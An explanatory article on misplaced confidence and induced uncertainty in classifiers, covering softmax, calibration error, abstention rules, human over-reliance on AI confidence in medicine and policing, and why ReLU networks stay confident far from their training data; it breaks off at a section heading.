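# Misplaced confidence and artificially induced uncertainty in classifiers

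## What do confidence and uncertainty mean in a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier may sort photographs of skin into melanoma and a few harmless conditions. A tabular classifier may use the columns of a loan application to predict whether the applicant will repay. Many classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples and report a probability for every class along with their answer. People and other software act on these probabilities. For example, a clinic might accept a diagnosis with a probability of 95 percent but pass one with a probability of 55 percent to a doctor.

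A classifier has misplaced confidence when it reports high probabilities for answers that are often wrong. Uncertainty is artificially induced when someone alters a classifier so that it reports low probabilities where it would otherwise have reported high ones. The motives range from safety to concealed discrimination. Both ideas presuppose a standard for judging whether a reported probability is too high or too low.

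### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a skin classifier with three classes (mole, birthmark, melanoma) outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Softmax exponentiates these to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier's answer is "mole", and its confidence, the largest softmax output, is 0.665.

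Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. *MedFormer-UR* (2026), which presents a classifier for medical images, notes that the probabilities therefore encode a relative preference among the classes and do not measure how much evidence supports the preferred one. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "mole" by twenty percentage points, to 0.867, although the order of the classes stays the same.

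Confidence doesn't measure how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, so some researchers prefer entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, at the uniform output, where all $C$ classes have equal probability. For three classes the maximum is 1.10, and the output for the photograph above has an entropy of 0.83.

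Entropy can also be interpreted as an expected penalty, an idea that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) takes from decision theory. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the true class. The entropy is the expected penalty if the forecast's probabilities are right. Calculations on the output alone cannot show whether they are right.

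### Calibration

Settling it takes a comparison with outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the standard with an example: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In general, a classifier with answer $\hat{Y}$ and confidence $\hat{P}$ is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

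A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is below it. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single diagnosis made with 0.8 confidence can turn out right or wrong without showing that 0.8 was incorrect.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions:

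$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 80 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 64 are correct, and 20 at confidence 0.6, of which 12 are correct. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin, 0.1 below the confidence, and 0.6 in the second, equal to the confidence. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE would also be 0.08 if the first 80 predictions had come with confidence 0.7, so distinguishing overconfidence from underconfidence requires further information, such as a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence.

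The ECE is easy to compute, but it can miss miscalibration because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a bin holds 40 predictions at 0.85, of which 38 are correct, and 40 at 0.95, of which 34 are correct. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Finer bins help until they hold too few cases to give a stable accuracy. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a mathematical result that no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error without assumptions about the data, however large the sample. The paper's alternative to the ECE uses no bins. It sorts the predictions by reported probability and multiplies the errors of neighbours in the list, so that errors that persist in one direction add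 up while random ones tend to cancel.

The ECE is also an average, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that it cannot detect differences in calibration between subsets of the data. The 80 predictions at 0.9 in the worked case might come from two hospitals, 60 from one with 54 correct and 20 from the other with 10 correct. The tool would then be perfectly calibrated at the first hospital and wrong half the time at 90 percent confidence at the second, but the ECE would still be 0.08.

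A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence is useful for finding errors. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this effect wherever accuracy is high.

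In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was markedly overconfident, while a small, older one was close to calibrated. This result does not hold for neural networks in general, though it is often repeated as if it did. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs, including Vision Transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. It divides all logits by one number $T$, which the developer fits on held-out labelled data. A $T$ above one lowers confidence and a $T$ below one raises it (the doubling in the example above amounts to $T$ = 0.5), but the classifier's answer never changes. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective on test data from the same source as the data used to fit $T$.

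### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

A low probability can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when the image is blurred, two conditions look alike, or experts disagree about the label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for instance because a disease was rare in the training set or the hospital has changed scanners since training. A better-trained model would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

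A single softmax vector cannot show whether a classifier is uncertain because the evidence conflicts or because it is missing. With four classes, the output (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) may mean that the training data contain many similar inputs, divided evenly among the classes, or that they contain none. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) makes this point in arguing for a separate output that records missing evidence.

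Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, show in a small synthetic experiment that softmax entropy can miss a change in the kind of uncertainty. They placed a test point midway between clouds of labelled points and moved the clouds towards it. At first the point lay in empty space, so the uncertainty there was largely epistemic. As the clouds closed in and overlapped, the epistemic part fell and the aleatoric part rose. The softmax output stayed uniform throughout, so its entropy did not change. A quantity they call formability did change. It measures how far the probability of a label rises when one fine-tunes the model on the test point with that label attached. The rise is small where data are dense and large, for any label, where they are sparse.

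A more common approach is to train several networks and compare them. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the two extremes. For example, three networks might each output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), or each might put all its probability on a different class. The average is uniform in both cases, with entropy 1.10. The standard decomposition takes the average entropy of the individual networks as the aleatoric part and the remainder as the epistemic part, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first case and entirely epistemic in the second. A single probability vector can't separate the two parts because it doesn't show how much the networks disagree.

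Disagreement between networks is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, however. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can shrink to zero while real ignorance remains, because training can drive all the networks to the same function. Young also disputes the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In the counterexample, every training example comes from one region, where labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit determines the label in a second region. Only data from the second region can reduce the uncertainty there, and one observation is enough to remove it. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and consider the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty too coarse for all the quantities researchers have attached to it. *Position* (2025), a critique aimed at language-model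 agents, shows that the same case can count as maximal epistemic uncertainty under one definition and minimal under another. The two terms remain useful for naming causes of uncertainty but are much less reliable as a guide to measuring it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

Epistemic uncertainty is greatest for an out-of-distribution input, which comes from a different source than the training data. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, gives two examples for a dog-breed classifier. One is a photo of a cat, for which none of the available answers is right. The other is a photo of a dog in the snow, when all the training photos were taken in summer. The correct breed is among the available answers, but the model is prone to miss it. Schuster contrasts these outliers with ambiguous inputs, such as a dog with the build of one breed and the coat of another, for which too many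 answers seem likely.

In either case it may be better to give no answer. Abstention means withholding a prediction, and the simplest rule compares confidence with a threshold $\tau$:

- if the largest softmax output is at least $\tau$, return the answer;
- if it is below $\tau$, return none, and pass the case to a person or another procedure.

Rabanser (2025), in the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the theory of such rules to work by Chow in 1957. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $c$, then answering with a true probability $p$ of being right has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so abstaining is better when $p$ is below $1 - c$. Abstaining can raise accuracy on the remaining cases, but it lowers coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. In the worked case above, a threshold of 0.7 withholds the 20 predictions at 0.6, which reduces coverage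 to 80 percent and raises accuracy on the answered cases from 76 to 80 percent.

The derivation assumes that $p$ is the true probability, but in practice the rule uses the reported one. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier with logits 2, 1 and 0 withholds its answer because its confidence is 0.665, while the one with logits 4, 2 and 0 returns the same answer with a confidence of 0.867. Anyone who controls the scale of the logits can therefore control who gets an answer. The rule also catches an unfamiliar input only if confidence drops on it, which the softmax formula does not ensure. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements from nearly a decade of research that softmax outputs do not reliably flag inputs far from the training data.

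### Three meanings of "uncertain"

Calling a classifier uncertain about an input can mean that its output shows low confidence, or that it is often wrong on inputs of that kind, which may not be visible in the output. It can also refer to the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and logits. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses a probe, a small classifier (here a single linear layer) that learns to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is correct. The probe's estimate may differ from the probability in the output.

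Genuine uncertainty is low confidence that reflects how often the model would be wrong. If a classifier reports 0.4 confidence on each of 100 photographs and gets 40 right, its uncertainty is genuine, but if it gets 90 right, its confidence is far too low. This mismatch may be an accident of training, so *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) treats it as grounds for investigation, not as proof of tampering.

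Induced uncertainty is low confidence produced by deliberately changing a model or its training, on inputs where the model would otherwise have been confident. It typically leaves a gap between the three things that "uncertain" can mean, and where the gap falls depends on the method. Rabanser and colleagues study a change that lowers confidence while preserving the correct answer, which creates a gap between the output and the error rate. Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, aim for a uniform output on chosen images, where every class gets the same probability and there is no answer to score. They observe that zeroing a network's last layer makes every output uniform. The earlier layers could stay unchanged, so the gap in that case is between the output and the activations. Hager and colleagues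 degrade a copy of a language model so that its accuracy falls too, which leaves a gap between the copy and the original. When the original confidence was misplaced, as it can be on unfamiliar inputs, deliberately lowering it closes a gap between the output and the error rate, so the induced uncertainty is accurate.

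## When is a confident error more dangerous than an uncertain one?

A wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it, and confidence often determines whether anybody checks it first. The pathology system in *Tailored for Real-World*, for example, uses a confidence score to filter out diagnoses that are unlikely to be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes software agents built from several language models, in which confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. A high-confidence error passes a check that would have flagged the same error at low confidence, and it passes every later check that depends on the same score. In a chain of models, it also becomes the input to the next step.

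### The price of a review

How much confidence is enough depends on costs. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, a review costs $r$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the chance of error is $\varepsilon$, acting without review has an expected cost of $\varepsilon L$, so a review is cheaper when

$$\varepsilon L > r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{r}{L}.$$

If a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and a review carries a loss of 5, the operator should review every case whose chance of error exceeds 5 percent and act on the rest. The confidence threshold is therefore 0.95. This is Chow's rule for abstention, with the loss from a review replacing the loss from giving no answer.

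If reviewers are wrong with probability $e$, a review costs $r + eL$ in expectation and the threshold rises to $r/L + e$. A reviewer error rate of 3 percent raises it from 5 to 8 percent. A review isn't worth paying for on cases where the reviewer is wrong as often as the classifier.

Now suppose a classifier handles 10,000 cases and reports a confidence of 0.99 on every one. This is accurate for the 9,500 cases that resemble its training data, but the other 500 are unfamiliar, and the classifier is right on only 80 percent of them. A confidence of 0.99 implies an expected loss of 1, well below the price of a review, so the system acts without review. The real expected loss on an unfamiliar case is 20, so over 500 cases the operator loses 7,500 more than reviews would have cost. The table compares three policies, again assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

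| Policy | Loss on 9,500 familiar cases | Loss on 500 unfamiliar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every case | 9,500 | 10,000 | 19,500 |
| Review only the unfamiliar cases | 9,500 | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| Review every case | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |

If the classifier had assigned a confidence of 0.80 to the unfamiliar cases, it would have made the same 100 mistakes, but the rule would have sent them all to a reviewer. The ECE is an average, so it barely reflects the problem. It is below 0.01 even though the unfamiliar 5 percent of cases contain more than half of the errors.

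When a classifier's predictions are acted on above a confidence threshold and reviewed below it, overconfidence does harm only if it moves a case across that threshold. A classifier that reports 0.99 and is right 96 percent of the time is overconfident, but it may still be accurate enough to justify acting without review. One that reports 0.90 and is right 70 percent of the time is much more overconfident, but its cases still go to review if the threshold is above 0.90. A confident error is therefore more dangerous than an uncertain one only when lower confidence would have triggered a check that caught the mistake.

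In any single case, needless doubt costs the operator less than misplaced confidence. Reviewing a correct answer wastes 5, while acting on a wrong one wastes 95, the loss of 100 minus the 5 a review would have cost. But needless reviews add up, and reviewing everything costs 38,000 more than the best policy in the table, about five times the avoidable loss from trusting the classifier everywhere.

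### What doubt costs the person judged

The operator's calculation leaves out the cost of delay to the person whose case is under review. Suppose a delay costs a loan applicant 30, and the 100 already covers everybody's losses from a wrong decision. Once the delay is counted, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 35 percent. A lender who pays only for the reviewer's time will still review every case above 5 percent. When the chance of error is between 5 and 35 percent, the review and the delay together cost more than the errors they prevent. If a "review" usually ends in refusal, the cost to applicants is higher still.

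These costs can fall unevenly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses abstention in consumer lending and in predictions of reoffending under United Kingdom law. Lending data often contain less about historically marginalised groups, so models tend to be more uncertain about their members. Applying the same uncertainty threshold to everyone then sends members of these groups to manual review more often, which is slower and varies between loan officers. One applicant can face manual review while another with similar creditworthiness gets an automated decision. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that such a rule risks unlawful indirect discrimination. They consider the case for discrimination stronger if the extra uncertainty comes from poor calibration within a group, which the operator could correct.

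Abstention also assumes that the human will decide better, but Sargeant and colleagues report that most human overrides of such predictions are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. On legal grounds, they prefer what they call selective friction, in which the reviewer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain, so nobody ends up in a separate procedure. It is unclear whether the flag improves decisions. A lender might treat it as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model had tentatively rated a good risk.

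### How people respond to stated confidence

Many systems have no fixed threshold. Instead, a person reads the output and decides how closely to check it, so the effect of misplaced confidence depends on the reader.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers can judge a language model's answers from its wording. In a first experiment, 122 people saw answers to exam and trivia questions with the model's explanation, but without its internal probability, and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. When the researchers paired correct answers with wrong ones, readers had rated the correct answer higher in about 59 to 60 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models' own probabilities favored the correct answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs, so most of the information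 about which answers were doubtful did not reach the readers.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence followed these phrases closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers judged reliability better. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, however, probably because few of them knew the subjects, and an accurate warning is of limited use to someone who can't find a better answer. The models in the study are now old, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds that recent ones are still overconfident on average.

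A cleaner test varies only the stated confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

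| Average stated confidence | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | not compared | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41.3% | not compared | 7.2 points |

Ten points of overconfidence removed well over a third of the benefit, and ten points of underconfidence removed slightly more. Only 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the fault. The two faults did about equal damage on this task because a wrong guess about a city is equally bad whichever fault led to it. The asymmetry in the lending and medical examples comes from how much harm each error does, and this experiment gives no evidence that people handle underconfidence any better than overconfidence.

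People can learn to correct for a biased source under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI improved from 55 percent correct in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. But the task was easier than most real work. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The AI's confidence was also distorted in the same way on every trial. A classifier that is accurate at 0.99 on familiar cases and wrong at 0.99 on rare, unfamiliar ones gives its users no consistent pattern to learn. Even with constant feedback, 44 percent of participants failed to adapt when the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence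 meant a probable error.

Seeing an answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. In the versions without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. Paying participants for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it.

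Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 7 of 30 with them, while very experienced readers did so 19 times with or without the marks. In *The Influence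 of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, residents who had categorised a case correctly still changed their management plan to fit a wrong AI estimate 19.4 percent of the time.

Deference of this kind undermines the cost calculation, which assumed that reviewers find the right answer. Suppose reviewers see the classifier's answer first and, like the inexperienced radiologists, correct only a fifth of its mistakes. On the unfamiliar cases above, the chance of error falls from 20 to 16 percent. A review then costs 5 plus an expected loss of 16, and the total of 21 is slightly worse than the expected loss of 20 without a review. The mammography figures come from a simulated product with a high error rate and don't transfer directly to practice, but they suggest that reviewers should form a view before they see the classifier's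 answer.

### Confident errors in medicine and policing

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained skin classifiers that matched dermatologists on standard tests at distinguishing melanomas from moles. The researchers then tried ordinary photographs, not selected for quality, from a veterans' teledermatology service. Their main model's confidence implied 90.7 percent accuracy on these images, but its actual accuracy was 77.2 percent, even though they had calibrated it beforehand on other data. For 24 of the 79 lesions with several images, different photographs of the same lesion led to different verdicts.

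The same model had not been trained on actinic or seborrheic keratoses, two other common skin growths, and had no category for them. It was rightly less confident on them than on moles, but about as confident on them as on melanomas. A confidence threshold high enough to reject the keratoses would therefore reject many melanomas too. Young and colleagues also trained models with a built-in option to abstain, but these rejected the keratoses no more often than the melanomas.

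A classifier that looks well calibrated can still make confident errors. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes a network for emergency departments that distinguishes between hives, shingles and cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. On 100 photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the network classified 96 correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The four errors had confidences of 0.69, 0.73, 0.97 and 1.00. A threshold of 0.95 would send the first two to a doctor but accept the other two. The last, a case of shingles classified as hives, passed every threshold the researchers tried. A map of the image regions that most influenced the answer highlighted background skin rather than the rash.

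The network would also assign a drug rash or a blood clot in the leg to one of its three conditions, because it has no other option. Lee and colleagues included no such cases, so nobody knows how confident it would be about them, and they advise against using the network alone for triage. Nine doctors and nurses classified the same images with and without the network's answers, and none of them made a new error by following it. This is weak reassurance, because they saw the answers without the probabilities and, with one exception, had classified the four problem images correctly without help. Both skin studies used stored images, so they show how confident errors arise but not how often those errors harm patients.

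Confident errors have caused harm in policing. Face recognition software compares a photograph with a database and reports a match score, which measures how similar two images are. A score given as a percentage is easy to misread as the probability that the images show the same person. In September 2023, security staff at a casino in Reno, Nevada, detained the truck driver Jason Killinger because their system had matched him to a man the casino had banned. According to the court complaint reproduced by the legal website The Civil Rights Lawyer (2026), the staff told a police officer of a "100 percent match", and the officer then refused to look at Killinger's other identification. The complaint lists a driver's licence, a debit card and the casino's player card, all in Killinger's name. These are allegations, but in bodycam footage quoted by Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible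 Liability*, the officer concedes that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger" and still cites the match. IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* reports that a federal judge has since allowed the city to be a defendant.

Jalil Richardson went to jail despite a lower match score, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Jacksonville investigators used face recognition on surveillance footage of a man selling a stolen car, and it flagged Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards placed him at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two children as a result. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but Reason identifies only one other investigative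 step, a photo lineup.

A lineup is a poor check on a false match. In a lawsuit over another arrest that followed a Jacksonville search, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that the software is designed to pick out people who look like the culprit. An innocent candidate will then resemble the culprit more than the others in the lineup do, so witnesses will tend to choose that person. The organisation has counted at least 15 people whom police in the United States have arrested since 2019 after bad matches. The published accounts don't establish why the software erred in each case, so they are better evidence of how people use a score than of how classifiers handle unfamiliar inputs. A confident verdict on a corrupted personal record could mislead the people who review it in the same way.

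### When warnings fail

Richardson's case also shows that an uncertain score helps only if someone takes the uncertainty into account. Even if an 85 percent match is read as a probability, it leaves a 15 percent chance of error, which is far too high for an arrest when a call to an employer could settle the matter.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, observed the same failure among specialists. Eight pathologists examined 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without an AI tool that displayed a diagnosis and its confidence, both as a percentage and as "high" or "low". The tool improved their detection of invasive cancer overall, but in 19 of 312 assisted readings of cancer slides, both the tool and the pathologist missed the cancer. These 19 readings involved only six slides, all of which the tool had labelled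 low confidence. In five of the 19, the pathologist found the cancer when reading the same slide without the tool. The low-confidence label was justified and visible, but less experienced pathologists followed the tool's diagnosis anyway. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a more prominent warning, such as a pop-up alert.

More prominent warnings work only while they are rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that hedges on every answer provides no useful signal, and Sargeant and colleagues expect flags to become less effective if too many cases carry one. The operator also has a financial reason to turn them off. In the table of policies, reviewing every case costs 50,000 and reviewing none costs 19,500, so a classifier that flags every case for review costs the operator more than one that flags none. Telling users about a model's bias may not help either. In a second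 experiment, Li and colleagues gave participants feedback and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three quarters recognised the problem, and they followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall results did not significantly improve.

Good calibration does not make any single decision safe. Under the best policy above, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the familiar cases, but 95 of them are confident errors that nobody reviews, and these account for 9,500 of the remaining loss of 12,000. The operator accepts these errors because reviewing all the familiar cases would cost more. More severe harms justify review at lower error rates. If a wrongful arrest costs 100,000 and checking an alibi costs 50, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.05 percent. To show with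 95 percent confidence that the error rate at a given score is that low, a developer would need about 6,000 matches at that score with no errors. Without such evidence, the police should check the alibi even when the software reports a score of 100 percent.

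## Why are classifiers confident on unfamiliar inputs, and can training prevent it?

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. A network trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate the two, and if an aeroplane shares some of them, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that we shouldn't expect such a network to recognise the aeroplane as foreign, because no training example penalised the mistake. One very common type of network is mathematically guaranteed to be highly confident on some unfamiliar inputs.

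### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks. These networks pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums, adds constants known as biases, and applies the function $\max(0, t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so every logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). The points where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own affine formula. Convolutions, residual connections and max pooling, the other usual components of image networks, preserve this structure.

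The proof follows a ray from the origin, which means taking an input $x$ and multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$.

1. A straight line between two points of a region stays inside the region, so a ray that leaves a region never comes back. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. Inside that region, the logit of class $k$ is $s_k\alpha + a_k$. The slope $s_k$ depends on the direction of the ray, and $a_k$ is a constant.
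3. The class with the steepest slope eventually overtakes the others, and its lead grows without limit. If this is class $m$, softmax gives it the probability

$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{(s_k - s_m)\alpha + a_k - a_m}}.$$

Every difference $s_k - s_m$ is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose a classifier has a single input $x$ and two classes, with logits $2x$ and $-x$. For positive $x$, the first logit is larger by $3x$, so the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-3x})$. This is about 0.95 at $x = 1$ and differs from 1 by only about $10^{-13}$ at $x = 10$. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident at 10, far outside that range, than anywhere within it.

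The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights in any region. It holds for almost every direction, except those in which the two steepest slopes are equal. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical weights in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant across the region.

Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence to more distant inputs. Dividing the logits in the example by 10 lowers the confidence at $x = 10$ to 0.95, but at $x = 100$ it is again within $10^{-13}$ of 1. Hein and colleagues show that the architecture is the cause by comparing it with an older design, the radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps all fade with distance, so every logit approaches zero far from the data and the output becomes uniform.

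### Why images often behave differently

The theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so no valid image lies arbitrarily far from the origin. Tabular data often have no such limit. For example, typing an income with three extra zeros moves a loan application far along a straight line, and the theorem's reasoning applies unless the leading classes have equal slopes with respect to income.

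The theorem does not apply to some architectures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation bounds them only on the training data. Bounded logits prevent confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but they can still be far enough apart to give a confidence of 0.99.

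Restricting pixels to a fixed range does little to prevent high confidence either. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a normally trained network reported 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid range, about 99 percent or more still received over 95 percent confidence.

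The same networks gave less extreme confidences on real images than on these artificial ones. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on test photographs of its own classes, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.76 on photographs of other objects. It was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above the 0.1 of a uniform output. The average reached 1.00 only when the researchers searched the neighbourhood of noise images for the most confident response.

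In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that this decline is part of a general pattern. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with shifts such as added blur, photographs replaced by sketches, and product reviews from new users. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's predictions generally came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with the usual training loss, that constant is the share of each class in the training data.

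Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the activations. Trained weights respond strongly to a small set of directions, and familiar inputs produce activations along them. Activations from unfamiliar inputs mostly lie outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output. When they set the activations in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the class shares.

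A small change to the earlier example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the logits are $2h$ and $-h$, where $h$ is the strength of the network's internal response. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers makes $h$ grow, and confidence tends to 1. Blurring a photograph may make $h$ shrink, and confidence then tends to 0.5, the share of each class if the training data contain equal numbers of both. Either change can make an input unfamiliar. The exceptions Kang and colleagues report fit this account. Digits they had deliberately altered to cause misclassification produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces had the same effect on the predictions of a network that estimates age, possibly because the network processed rough texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues cannot yet predict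 which shifts will cause the drift. They also measured averages over whole datasets, which can fall while confidence on individual inputs stays near 1.

Even when the drift occurs, it does not always make a classifier cautious. If 98 percent of the transactions in a bank's training data are legitimate, the constant prediction is "legitimate" with a confidence of 0.98, so a fraud detector that drifts towards it will let unfamiliar transactions through.

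Kang and colleagues propose changing what the network predicts, so that the constant output it tends toward on unfamiliar inputs corresponds to a safe action. In their test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is the best choice if the network ignores the image. A network trained to predict the points for each action abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

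### Measuring detection

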